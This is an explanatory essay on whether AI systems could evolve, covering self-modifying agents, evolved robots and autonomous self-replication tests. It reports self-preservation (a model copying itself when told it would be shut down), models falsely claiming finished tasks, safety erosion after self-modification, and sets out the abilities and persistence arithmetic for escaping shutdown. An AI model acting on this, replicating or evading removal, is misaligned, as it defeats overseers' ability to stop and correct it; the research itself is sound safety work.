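The survey concludes that where no such test exists, reliable progress still depends on human feedback, which people give rarely and can give only in small amounts. The survey also reviews nearly 100 studies from psychology, education and economics, which indicate that using AI without safeguards can weaken people's ability to judge independently, often without their noticing. The effect varies with the task and the design of the system. Where this happens, people become worse at selecting among AI systems as the systems improve, so human control could plausibly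 erode even if no AI ever resists it.

### Whether self-modification makes agents less safe

Developers usually test an agent's safety before they release it. If the agent then changes itself, the results may no longer apply. Shao and colleagues measured this for several kinds of change. In their most striking experiment, a coding agent worked on SWE-bench problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped, while its weights stayed the same. It refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code before the experiment but only 54.4 percent once it had its notes. The share of requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. With the notes, it neither refused nor successfully carried out about a quarter of the requests.

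Training had a similar effect. The Absolute-Zero and AgentGen models all scored worse on safety tests after they had trained on their own material. When the researchers repeated Absolute-Zero's training and tested the model every 10 steps, its safety declined gradually over 200 steps. After its own training, SEAgent carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused, and no longer avoided links to fraudulent websites.

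Agents can also learn the wrong goal from memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback on them. For instance, a service agent might see that refunds had earned good ratings and start offering them to customers who hadn't asked. In more than 60 percent of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good feedback even though it harmed the user or the business. GPT-5 did so least often. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents would build up misleading memories in normal use.

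*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents over a longer period in a simulated household. The agents saved experience only from harmless tasks, and every 20 steps the researchers measured how often attacks on the agents succeeded. With every model tested, the success rate rose sharply early on, then levelled off and never returned to its starting level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

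Before-and-after tests leave some doubt about whether self-modification caused a particular failure. Das and colleagues therefore compared each self-modifying agent with an otherwise identical agent that couldn't modify itself. The agents were personal assistants for a fictional user whose emails, calendar, finances and health records filled 89 files. The self-modifying agents first worked through ordinary tasks, during which they could change their operating instructions, memory handling or tools. The researchers then blocked further changes and gave them tasks in which a newly acquired habit might do harm. For example, an assistant that has learned to combine medical and insurance records for a doctor's appointment shouldn't do the same for an employer.

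Across 48 sequences of tasks and three recent models, the self-modifying agents usually completed more of the later tasks than their unmodified twins, but also had safety failures that the twins did not. The study's design partly guaranteed this difference in safety, because the researchers kept only safety tests that an unmodified agent passed, then used a program to reword the tasks in search of failures. The study is good evidence that self-modification can cause such failures, but it can't show how common they would be.

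These experiments provide some evidence on whether breeding AI for capability also makes it harder to control, a dispute that had rested mainly on analogies. The same changes that made the assistants more useful also led some of them to disclose private information or skip a confirmation. However, these lapses look more like carelessness than an attempt to evade control, and a study that searches for failures will exaggerate the link between capability and unsafe behavior.

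The decline came from changes in each agent as it learned, which is transmission rather than selection in the Price equation. Selection could add to the decline if an operator made more copies of the agents that finished the most work and those agents had also learned the worst behavior.

Some evidence suggests that the decline is avoidable. Das and colleagues found that the agents' written reasoning changed along with their behaviour, and that a monitor reading it could reduce unsafe behaviour with few false alarms. This is the most direct evidence because it concerns the same failures. The monitor works only if the written reasoning reflects what the agent does next, so an agent that evolved under pressure from such a monitor might be harder to catch.

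Other methods address the probable cause, which is that agents apply a useful lesson too widely. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026), from Meta, describes an agent that revises the notes it used after each task. It corrected lessons that were outdated or too general, and outperformed rival methods on three benchmarks. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which a change that helps with new tasks damages an agent's earlier abilities. Its method evaluates each proposed change and adopts it only if the agent can still do what it could before. Both methods aim to improve performance, but developers could add safety tests to the evaluation of proposed changes.

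Zhang and colleagues saw no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced. Their review focused on performance and changes to the code, so it might not have revealed a drop in refusals like the one Shao and colleagues measured.

### Which Darwinian conditions these systems meet

The table applies the four Darwinian conditions to the main systems.

| System | Multiplication | Heredity | Variation | Success that depends on variation | Work left to people or a fixed program |
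|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, one new agent per round | Yes, through the parent's code | Yes, the parent writes the change | Yes, high scorers get more chances to reproduce | Choosing parents, testing, storing and starting agents |
| Continual Harness | No, one agent continues throughout | Partly, its notes and skills persist but it has no offspring | Yes, the agent and the Refiner make edits | No, there are no rival versions | Starting each run, setting its limits, triggering the Refiner |
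| Gödel Agent | No, one agent alters itself | Partly, changes persist in the same agent | Yes, the agent edits its own program | No, there are no rival versions | Setting the tasks and starting the agent |
| Prime Agent | No, people start new sessions | Yes, saved items can carry over to later sessions | Yes, the agent requests edits | No, though people can restore an older version | Applying and recording edits, protecting the basic prompt |
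| Absolute-Zero | No, one model trains | Partly, training builds on the existing weights | Yes, through self-made problems | Only among answers, not among models | Running the training procedure and supplying the computers |
| Self-rewarding model | No, one model trains | Partly, training builds on the existing weights | Yes, through its own answers | Only among answers, which the model grades | Writing the training procedure and starting each round |

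Only the Darwin Gödel Machine meets all four criteria, and it does so as a breeder's population. Its agents write their own variations, but they can't start a copy, choose a parent or decide what counts as success. The other systems show learning or self-modification in the sense set out earlier. Fang and colleagues likewise judged in 2025 that existing systems were far from safe, open-ended self-evolution.

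Closing the gap between the two groups would take little engineering. An operator could run many copies of an agent like Continual Harness and start each new batch from the most successful. This would add the missing multiplication and selection without any advance in the underlying model. The operator would still be choosing which agents to copy, as a breeder does, but might know little about the tenth generation from having tested the first.

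Skills could also evolve separately from the agents that use them. A skill is a short program that another agent can copy. If many agents shared a library of skills, the most reused ones would spread and the rest would fall out of use, without any agent having to reproduce. A flawed skill could also spread if it appeared to work. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, tool-building agents created and reused tools with potential security weaknesses in more than 76 percent of cases, and agents failed to reject malicious tools from the internet nearly 93 percent of the time.

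## Experiments in robot evolution and self-reproduction

Every system described so far runs on computers that people build, power and repair. Robots could in principle take over some of that work, because they can handle materials, return to a charger and replace a broken part. A population of robots might eventually maintain itself and build its own successors. Ali Hossaini, of King's College London, sees a basic difference between living things and present AI in that organisms draw energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, whereas autonomous systems only pursue goals that others assign them.

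Software may not need a body to evolve. A copy of a program needs storage and processor time, which data centres already provide, and a system that could rent computing power would not have to own a machine. The Brighter Side of News notes that an AI system doesn't need robot hands to deceive or manipulate people. A body therefore matters much less to whether AI could begin to evolve than to whether evolving AI could ever do without people.

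### Evolved robots before language models

In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack presented the GOLEM project, which evolved robots' bodies and controllers (the programs that move them) together in a simulation, then fabricated the results. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) points out that all the evolution happened in the simulation and that the finished robots had no sensors. People also had to supply the working components, since even in 2021 no 3D printer could make a complete robot with its computer, battery, sensors and motors.

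Gusz Eiben, a computer scientist in Amsterdam, wanted to move the whole process out of the computer. *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution* calls his 2012 paper the earliest, as far as its authors know, to deal specifically with the artificial evolution of physical things. In that paper, Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012), in *Embodied artificial evolution*, set out four properties that such a system should have:

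- Its members are physical objects.
- They are really born and really die, so reproduction makes a new object and selection removes one.
- The environment does the selecting, either alone or together with a task that people set.
- No central program runs the process, and the members themselves "decide" when and with whom to mate.

This comes close to the ecosystem scenario, but Eiben and his co-authors proposed it as an engineering goal and had no experiment to report. The main obstacle was birth, because nobody knew how to engineer a system in which robots produce new robots. They also expected population size to be hard to control, since a physical population can die out or grow out of control, unlike a simulated one whose size the programmer fixes.

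Later projects solved parts of the problem. In 2005, a robot made of blocks called Molecubes built a replica of itself from more blocks, but it carried no genetic description that could mutate, so every copy was identical. The Tadro project of 2012 had both heredity and variation. Its robots swam like tadpoles towards a light, and they inherited the length and stiffness of their tails. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, researchers made each new tail by hand from gelatine, and the experiment ran for 10 generations with a population of three.

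The Robot Baby Project (2016) produced offspring from genetically encoded robots and placed them in their parents' environment. By 2019, the Autonomous Robot Evolution project could build such robots automatically, now with sensors. Eiben and colleagues describe how such a facility can work. Software first mutates one robot's specification or combines two. A printer makes the body parts, and robot arms fetch ready-made motors, batteries and computer boards from a store and assemble the robot. The facility then installs the control program and switches the robot on. This can fairly be called robot reproduction, but the parents contribute only data. People own the facility, stock the store and can halt the process, so this is a breeder scenario in hardware.

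Most evolution of robot bodies has stayed in simulation, where experiments can include far more bodies. Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, combined evolution with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Each run began with 576 different bodies, built from a ball for a head and cylinders for limbs. A neural network learned to control each body, and the body's fitness was its average reward at the end of learning. The program repeatedly compared four bodies and created a mutated child of the best one, perhaps with an extra limb or a looser joint. The child inherited its parent's body but had to learn to move from scratch.

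The population's average fitness roughly tripled on flat and on rough ground, and doubled in the harder task of pushing a box across rough ground. Evolution also favoured bodies that learned faster, a Baldwin effect in bodies rather than instincts. Bodies from the box-pushing environment then did better than those from flat ground on seven of eight new tasks. They also used less energy, although the researchers had not selected for efficiency. But the researchers had chosen the building blocks, possible mutations, left-right symmetry, environments and rewards, and the bodies existed only in simulation.

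### Language models that write robot code

Alter3, a humanoid robot in Tokyo, runs the kind of AI-written code that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point to. Its face and body have 43 joints powered by compressed air, which programmers once had to adjust by hand to produce a convincing pose. In *From text to motion*, Yoshida, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) automated this with GPT-4. When a user types a request such as "take a selfie", GPT-4 expands it into about ten lines that describe the movement in exaggerated detail, then turns each line into 20 to 30 lines of Python that set the joints.

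The researchers showed 124 people videos of nine movements and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how well the robot expressed each action. Taking a selfie scored 2.7, pretending to be a ghost 3.4, and playing metal music 4.2 after someone corrected the robot verbally. As a group, the movements scored significantly higher than random movements with made-up labels.

People had written the description of every joint, including which number means up and which means down, and a filter removed risky code before it ran. Alter3 can't walk, and the experiment didn't change its body. GPT-4 is an old model, so its scores are weak evidence of how well current ones would do. The experiment does show that a language model can vary a robot's behaviour without special training, as it can vary a prompt or a program, but Alter3 has no offspring to inherit the changes.

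Robot controllers have since become more general. *ISEED*, a 2026 paper on humanoid robots, describes models that combine vision, language and action, which developers can adapt to different tasks and robots. It expresses doubt that larger models and datasets alone will let robots keep adapting without limit. The ability to move a controller between bodies matters more for evolution, because a successful controller could spread through a fleet as a file, without anyone building another robot.

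### Robots that change their own bodies

The strongest recent work on robot bodies uses modules. Northwestern University's *Evolved Robots Are Born to Run and Refuse to Die* (2026) describes "legged metamachines" designed by evolutionary search. The journalist Clarence Oxford (2026) reports in *AI evolved legged robots reconfigure run and survive damage* that each module is a complete robot with its own motor, battery and computer. A single half-metre module can roll, turn and jump, and several together can run, recover from damage and take on new shapes. The metamachines crossed sand, mud and tree roots outdoors, although they had trained only in simulation.

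In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) investigated machines that grow by consuming other machines. Their modules, called Truss Links, joined into flat shapes and then folded into three-dimensional robots, according to Columbia Engineering's *Robot Metabolism*. One pyramid-shaped robot added an extra link and used it as a walking stick, which raised its downhill speed by more than 66.5 percent. Lipson, who also worked on the project, said that robot minds had advanced enormously in a decade while robot bodies remained "monolithic, unadaptive, and unrecyclable".

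In both projects, a robot is less tied to one fixed body. A damaged robot could be worth repairing with parts from another, and a shape that works could be rebuilt wherever there are enough modules. But the robots don't make the modules, which are the complicated part.

In February 2026 three researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing proposed to combine changes in software and hardware. Feng, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Self-evolving Embodied AI*, want a robot to do six things for itself:

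- revise its memory
- choose and change its tasks
- update its predictions about its surroundings
- adjust its internal picture of its own body
- redesign the model that controls it
- change the physical body when software alone can't solve a problem

The changes would affect one another. A new arm would make some memories irrelevant and some new tasks possible, and those tasks might require another change to the body.

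Feng and colleagues call this a vision rather than a mature technical system and say that no existing system runs the whole loop. They rate memory and prediction as the most feasible parts. Continual Harness, the game-playing agent that rewrote its own notes and skills, already does something similar to the memory part. The least mature software part is the model redesigning itself. Robots can rearrange or swap modules within a design that people have fixed, but robots that develop a fundamentally new kind of body remain "largely unrealized", because new hardware may take a long time to design, make and test.

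Even the complete loop would be self-modification that extends to the body rather than Darwinian evolution, because the agent doesn't have to leave descendants. If a company built more robots like the most successful ones, the new robots would come from factories rather than from the robots themselves.

### What physical self-reproduction requires

To reproduce without people, a robot would need to complete every step in the table. Machines have done several of these steps on their own, but only with materials or equipment that people supplied.

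| Requirement | What machines have done without human hands | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| A varied design | Software mutates and combines specifications | The building blocks and the measure of success |
| Structural parts | 3D printers make them | Printers and raw material |
| Chips, sensors, motors and batteries | Nothing in these projects | All of them |
| Assembly | Robot arms have built new robots, and modules have joined up by themselves | The arms, or the finished modules |
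| Energy | Robots can recharge at a docking station | Electricity and the station |
| Repair | Modular robots keep moving after damage and take in spare modules | The spare modules |

Assembly is the step closest to being solved. *Toward Growing Robots* lists an early proof of concept in which up to 30 modules, each 5 centimetres wide, floated on a table and replicated a structure from randomly arranged parts. But in 2012 Eiben and colleagues concluded that no technique for self-reproducing machines could make complex functional components, and the 2019 facility still took them from a stock of parts. Chip factories are among the most complicated things people build, so assembling robots from finished chips is easier than making the chips.

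Some researchers want machines to build things from raw material. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* describes an attempt to develop a self-replicating machine for the Moon. The machine would extract its material and energy from lunar resources and use the waste of one process as the input of another. A 3D printer would play the role of ribosomes, which build proteins in cells from genetic instructions. *AutoFac* (2021) proposes autonomous factories that would evolve and build robots in remote or dangerous places. Neither project is a working self-reproducing system.

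The missing step also gives people a means of control. Eiben and colleagues recommend that robots reproduce only in a few central facilities with a kill switch, or that they depend on an ingredient whose supply people control. Chips are already such an ingredient. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also call for central control over all AI reproduction, which is far easier to achieve for robots than for files, since anyone with a disk can copy a file.

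Control over parts doesn't remove every danger. Eiben and colleagues argue that robots wouldn't need human intelligence to do serious harm, because large numbers of them could cooperate as ants and wasps do. They imagine a population stripping an area of resources like a plague of locusts, and robots bred for a task cutting up car tyres because they need rubber. They think robots are very unlikely to find a way to reproduce outside the central facility, but could more realistically evolve to stop sharing the data people use to monitor them. The locust comparison fails for robots that can't make their own chips, because they couldn't turn the resources they strip into more robots the way locusts turn crops into more locusts. The tyre example could happen even if a breeder chose which robots reproduced, because it requires only a badly chosen measure of success.

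### How long a generation takes

Gupta and colleagues' simulation trained 4,000 bodies over about 10 generations in less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors. Each body went through 5 million cycles of sensing and acting. A physical robot can't run faster than real time. If each cycle took a tenth of a second, about the shortest interval at which Alter3 accepts commands, 5 million cycles would take almost six days. Training 4,000 bodies would take about 80 days, even with 288 robots learning at once, as many as the simulation trained in parallel.

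Robots can avoid most of that delay by learning in simulation first, as the metamachines did, but somebody or something still has to build them. At a hypothetical rate of one robot a day, a facility would need about 11 years to make 4,000. Faster design would hardly help. The University of Vermont describes an AI program that designs walking robots from scratch in seconds on a cheap personal computer, so building and testing already take nearly all the time.

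The calculation would change if machines could also build the facilities. If a factory and each of its copies made one working copy a year, there would be 1,024 factories after ten years. That is why the lunar project aims at self-replication, and it means that slow generations could still lead to rapid growth in the long run. But this growth can't start until machines can make every part of the factory, including its chips.

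### Whether robots matter to the timetable

For the coming years, the trend toward embodied AI adds little to the case for evolvable AI. Robot bodies evolve in simulations or in facilities that people run, and the one step that no project has automated is among the hardest in manufacturing. VU Amsterdam, where Eiben works, describes his evolved robots as "the first tiny steps on a long way" to embodied intelligence. Controllers are a partial exception, because they are software and could spread through existing robots. They would evolve like other AI software but could cause physical damage more directly.

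The proponents' best answer is that AI doesn't need robots to evolve. Müller and colleagues did not mention robots when they argued in July that the issue was urgent. Like a virus, software can rely on its hosts to maintain its environment, and companies will keep building data centres and making chips as long as AI is useful. This is a good answer to the objection that AI can't evolve without a body, but it also means that the urgency of their warning depends on what software can do on other people's machines.

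## Tests of whether AI systems can copy and sustain themselves

An AI system could spread without robots by running on other people's machines, but it would have to get onto those machines and stay there. AI safety researchers call this autonomous replication and worry about it mainly because a system with copies in unknown places would be very hard to switch off. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses it alongside cyberattacks, manipulation and deception. These researchers are concerned with control rather than evolution, so their tests cover copying and survival but provide little information about heredity or variation.

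### What replication requires

To replicate without help, an AI system needs five abilities:

- It has to obtain its own weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the weights of a closed model sit on its developer's servers, so the system would have to steal them.
- It has to obtain computing power, on a machine large enough to run the model.
- It has to pay for that machine, or find a host who pays without noticing or objecting.
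- It has to install a working copy, in which the model and its scaffold run together and respond to requests.
- It has to persist through updates, unpaid bills and attempts to remove it.

People can supply any of the resources an AI system needs to run, and they usually do. A hobbyist who installs an open-weight agent at home provides the weights, the machine and the electricity. A system without such a host would need an income. In a hypothetical case, a copy rents a machine for $2 an hour, or $48 a day. To also start a new copy every 20 days and give each one a reserve of $480, it would have to earn another $24 a day, or $72 in total. A copy that earned only $50 a day could keep itself running, but it would need 240 days to save the reserve for one new copy.

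### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, tests these abilities separately. It groups computing power and money as resources, and divides the problem into 20 families of tasks. The announcement gives two different figures for the number of individual tasks, 65 and 86. One family requires an agent to open an account with a cloud provider, and another requires it to move model weights off a machine protected by security measures of varying strength. In the recursive replication family, the agent has to set up a copy of itself on another machine, and the copy then has to do the same. All the tests ran in a sandbox, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

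The AI Security Institute tested seven frontier models. The best one scored above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of them on the hardest versions of the tasks. A task counted as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded, so a model that succeeds 7 percent of the time would have about an even chance of passing. This standard is reasonable for a system that can keep trying unnoticed, but too generous if the first failure alerts somebody.

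Models did well with clearly defined interfaces, such as the websites of cloud providers. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at a bank-style identity check, and they struggled to get past realistic protection of model weights and to set up copies that would keep running. The institute expected the identity check to become easier for models as image generation improved.

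Some of the failures may not reflect a lack of ability. Models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, skipped parts that seemed unethical, or refused to continue after recognising that they were in a simulation. A developer arguing that a model is safe because it can't replicate would first need to rule out such behaviour. A model that can't do the benchmark's component tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail to combine them.

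The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60 percent. They were better at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, than at installing themselves on the computers and keeping access. Models have improved since then, so the best systems would probably score higher now.

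However, 60 percent is an average over separate tasks, not the chance of completing them all in sequence. Suppose a system succeeds at five stages with probabilities of 90, 90, 80, 40 and 30 percent. The average is 66 percent, but if the stages are independent, the chance of completing all five in one attempt is under 8 percent. The later stages limit the system most, so progress on the early ones can raise the average without changing much in practice. But a system that could start again ten times without consequences would have about a 55 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The consequences of a failed attempt therefore matter as much as the success rate, and a sandbox test doesn't show them.

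### A full copy on a prepared machine

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could copy themselves from start to finish. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine, according to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*.

The group then extended the test to 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They define self-replication as creating "a running, separated copy" with the same functionality on a device the system can access. They used open-weight models because a closed model's weights stay with its developer. An agent built on a closed model can copy its scaffold, but every copy stops working if the developer turns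 off the server.

Each system began in one container (a lightweight virtual machine) and had to copy itself into another. The instruction was to replicate, and it included the credentials for the second container. The first container already held the weights, the agent's code and the scripts for starting the model. The researchers gave the system no step-by-step procedure and left some necessary software off the list of requirements so that it would have to work out what was missing. A trial succeeded if the model and the agent were both running in the second container and the agent answered a greeting. Larger models had two hours and smaller ones 40 minutes, to represent the time before a human supervisor would notice.

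Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, though the paper gives the number as nine in some passages. The best two, built on a large model from Mistral and a medium-sized one from Alibaba, each succeeded in seven trials. An Alibaba model with 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. Success rates rose with general ability (a correlation of about 0.69), and no model below a certain score on a general benchmark succeeded.

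Ten trials per model is a small sample. Seven successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 35 and 93 percent. A model that failed all ten times could still have a true rate of about 25 percent, so some of the other 21 systems may also have had the ability. All these models date from 2024 or January 2025 and are weak by current standards.

The main objection is that the researchers had done most of the difficult work. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a response on the forum LessWrong to the group's first paper, calls the task rather trivial because it took roughly 30 steps of a kind that language models do well. It adds that the system did not technically reach the threshold for autonomous replication set by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's version includes making money to pay for computing power. Computer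 viruses have also copied themselves for decades without any intelligence.

The larger study's set-up strengthens the objection. Both containers ran on the same physical server, so unplugging it would have stopped both the original and the copy. The test examined one of the five abilities, installation. The researchers supplied the weights, the machine and the electricity, and the copy had to persist only long enough to answer a greeting.

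Pan and colleagues reply that obtaining resources is a separate ability, and that people increasingly give agents access to other machines anyway, for example to manage servers. This is a fair defence of the experiment, because an agent with broad access to a company's servers would be in much the same position as the systems in the test. But it also means that the result applies where people have already granted access, which they can revoke.

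### Copying without being told to

Müller and colleagues' phrase self-replication "without explicit prompting" refers to an additional scenario in this study, with one of the Alibaba models. The system received a file with a notice that its old version would be permanently shut down for an upgrade, because of the risk that it might replicate. It was instructed to analyse the file and try to keep itself and its ongoing processes running during the upgrade. It then copied itself to another device.

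Nobody had told the system to make a copy, so the phrase is literally correct. But the instruction was to keep operating, and the file had mentioned replication. Pan and colleagues report that the system succeeded but give no success rate, so the result shows that a badly worded request can lead to copying, but not how often. The AI Security Institute found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

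In one of two other scenarios, the same model copied itself onto devices that, unlike the prepared machine, lacked essential software or had too little storage. In the other, the researchers told the system to prevent its own shutdown, and it was running again immediately after they stopped it. This single run, in which the system was following instructions, is the study's only evidence on persistence.

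### Tests on less cooperative machines

In the other study that Müller and colleagues cite, models copied themselves by exploiting security flaws, but the researchers had told them to replicate and used deliberately vulnerable test systems, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Jack Clark's *Import AI 467* describes a 2026 laboratory prototype that also used the computing power of the machines it reached to keep itself running.

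In October 2026 Anthropic published tests on whether small models could spread through cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises three results. A model with 9 billion weights got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. The researchers ran a model with 26 billion weights across 15 TV boxes, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. In a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed the full copying cycle and reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle.

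The speed of the TV boxes limits how quickly a model could copy itself. At 0.39 tokens per second, a model writes about 34,000 tokens a day. If planning and installing a copy took a million tokens (an invented figure), one copy would need about 30 days to make another. It would also need to take control of 15 more boxes, because a model of that size doesn't fit on one.

Anthropic called its result with the eight machines an upper bound on success in the real world, because anyone could access the imitation devices without a login. The devices were also too small to run the model that directed the copying, so it ran on a separate server. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. The Fudan group's definition of self-replication requires a copy that keeps working when the original is gone.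 He is right about self-replication by that definition, because switching off the one server would have stopped the spread.

Still, one system handled several machines in a row in this test, which did not happen in the Fudan experiments. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with under 30 billion weights could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Models small enough to run on this kind of host therefore could not yet direct the spread, and the open-weight model capable of it was too big to run there.

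### The reproduction number

One successful copy doesn't tell us whether a lineage would grow. That depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the product of two quantities:

R = successful copies per day × average days before shutdown

Suppose a copy makes one new copy every 20 days on average, or 0.05 a day. If copies last 14 days on average, each makes 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 new copies in its lifetime (R = 0.7), and the lineage dies out after an average of about 3.3 copies, including the first. If copies last 30 days on average, R is 1.5 and the lineage can grow.

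Even then, a lineage that starts from a single copy will probably fail. With constant rates, the first event in the life of a 30-day copy is reproduction with a probability of 60 percent and shutdown with a probability of 40 percent. After a reproduction there are two copies, and the lineage dies out only if the descendants of both do. If q is the probability of extinction, then:

q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

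The relevant solution is q = 1/R = 2/3, or about 0.67. The table shows how the outcome changes if the copying rate stays at 0.05 a day.

| Average days before shutdown | R | Chance that a single copy's line dies out | Average doubling time if R is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.7 | 100% | – |
| 20 | 1.0 | 100% | – |
| 30 | 1.5 | 67% | 42 days |
| 60 | 3.0 | 33% | 21 days |

In this example, defenders need to bring the average lifetime of a copy below 20 days, but they don't need to find every copy at once. If ten copies escaped independently and each lasted 30 days on average, however, the probability that all ten lines would die out would be (2/3)^10, or less than 2 percent.

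The formula assumes that copies are shut down independently, which is doubtful for identical software. A single update could close the same security gap on thousands of machines, and a cloud company that recognised one copy could search for all the others. Such mass removals make extinction more likely than 1/R. The copying rate would also fall as hosts that are easy to copy to ran out.

### Which quantities researchers have measured

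The experiments above measured how likely an attempt was to succeed under test conditions. They did not measure either quantity in the formula for a system in the outside world.

The Fudan results don't show how fast a system could copy itself outside the laboratory, because the experiment left out finding and paying for machines, which would probably take much longer than copying files onto them. If a system had a fresh machine with working credentials every two hours and succeeded 70 percent of the time, it could make 8.4 copies a day, and R would be above 1 even if copies lasted only three hours. Anthropic's test included movement between machines, but the network had only eight, and all of them were open.

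Evidence on income is limited to gifts from simulated people and similar exercises. The average time before shutdown is the least known quantity, because the researchers decided when each test run ended. Sandbox tests can't measure it, since it depends on how closely cloud companies, device owners and security firms watch their systems and how strongly they respond when they find something odd. Laboratory tests can therefore show that R is zero, if a system can't make a working copy, but they can't show that R is above 1.

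### Why copying is not yet evolution

A lineage with an R of 3 could cause a lot of trouble without evolving. Pan and colleagues require the replica to be "a precise copy", and if all copies are identical, selection has no differences to act on. For example, 100 identical copies might be split evenly between poorly monitored and well monitored machines. If those on poorly monitored machines leave two copies each and the others leave none, the next generation again has 100 copies, and they are no better at finding poorly monitored machines than their parents were. The parents' success differed only through luck, which they couldn't pass on. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero because the trait doesn't vary.

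The geneticist Walter Bodmer likewise argues in *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* that computers could succeed humans through evolution only if they replicated entirely without human intervention and kept improving their capacity to replicate. The tests described here concern only the first requirement.

The Fudan trials contained some variation. The same system hardly ever took exactly the same route twice, because language models choose their words partly at random. But a replica starts with the same weights and program as its parent, so it doesn't inherit the route that worked. It would if the parent also passed on notes like those Continual Harness keeps, and adding that step wouldn't require a scientific breakthrough.

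Müller and colleagues say that the self-copying results allow "a transition to the ecosystem scenario". That seems right in that one of the missing capabilities now exists in an early form. But defenders can deal with identical copies more easily, because they can recognise the same file wherever it appears. A lineage that varied would be harder to recognise, though many of its changes would also break something.

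### How to test for heritable change

*Self-Replicating Language Models* reported heredity over several generations, but in that experiment the surroundings ran and trained each model. In the self-copying tests, the systems did the copying themselves but had nothing new to pass on. A test of both self-copying and heredity would start with agents that differ in some part they can edit, such as their notes. Each agent would pass its notes to its copies, and the researchers would record every copy's parent.

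Researchers would first need to know whether offspring resemble their parents. If two groups of parents differ by 10 percentage points in how often they copy successfully, and their offspring differ by 6 points, 60 percent of the difference is heritable. Researchers would then check whether the trait affects how many copies an agent leaves. If the parents, weighted by their number of copies, are 5 points better than their generation's average, the next generation should improve by about 3 points.

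Two control runs would help rule out other explanations. In one, every new copy would get the original notes, which removes heredity. In the other, the researchers would delete copies at random and allow each survivor the same number of offspring, which removes selection. If copying improved only in the full experiment, both heredity and selection must have contributed. The researchers could also save the first version and let it compete on equal terms with its descendants twenty generations later, as microbiologists do with frozen bacteria.

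Such an experiment would need many more machines than the tests so far. In a standard model in which each new copy replaces a randomly chosen one, a variant that starts as a single copy and has no effect on copying speed takes over a population of eight in 12.5 percent of runs, by chance. A variant that copies itself 10 percent faster takes over in about 17 percent. Researchers would need hundreds of runs to tell the two apart. With 1,000 machines, the figures are 0.1 and 9 percent, so the difference would be much easier to detect.

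A population of agents that copy themselves and get better at it is also what safety researchers want to prevent. In a safer version of the experiment, a fixed program would do the copying inside a sealed network, and the agents could change only the notes they pass on. This could still show whether inherited notes make later generations better at a harmless task, without giving any agent practice at reproducing itself.

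## Observations of AI systems in use

Outside the laboratory, people copy, alter and discard huge numbers of AI models, prompts and agent files, and many of them do it in public. Nobody keeps a complete record of which system came from which, but researchers have begun to search the public traces for evidence of inheritance and selection.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models for others to download. A developer who uploads a modified model can name the model it came from, and these entries form family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs the trees from the records of 1.86 million models. One tree starts with an IBM language model that had 18 direct offspring. Five were fine-tuned versions, and the rest were quantizations, which store the weights less precisely to save memory.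 Only two of the 18 had offspring of their own, yet the family grew to 147 models over five generations. Some lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

The researchers treated each model's metadata (the short public record of its licence, languages, task and software) as its DNA, rather than comparing the models' weights. They scored the overlap between two records from 0 to 1, counting rare terms more heavily. For this comparison they used only fine-tuned models, because merged models have several parents, and quantizations and adapters rarely have offspring.

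Models from the same family on Hugging Face were more alike than random pairs, as expected if traits are inherited. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random mutation would not produce. If a parent's record has ten terms and each child changes one at random, each child shares nine terms with the parent, but two siblings usually share only eight. If every child changes the same term in the same way, siblings share all ten with each other. The changes must therefore have had a common direction.

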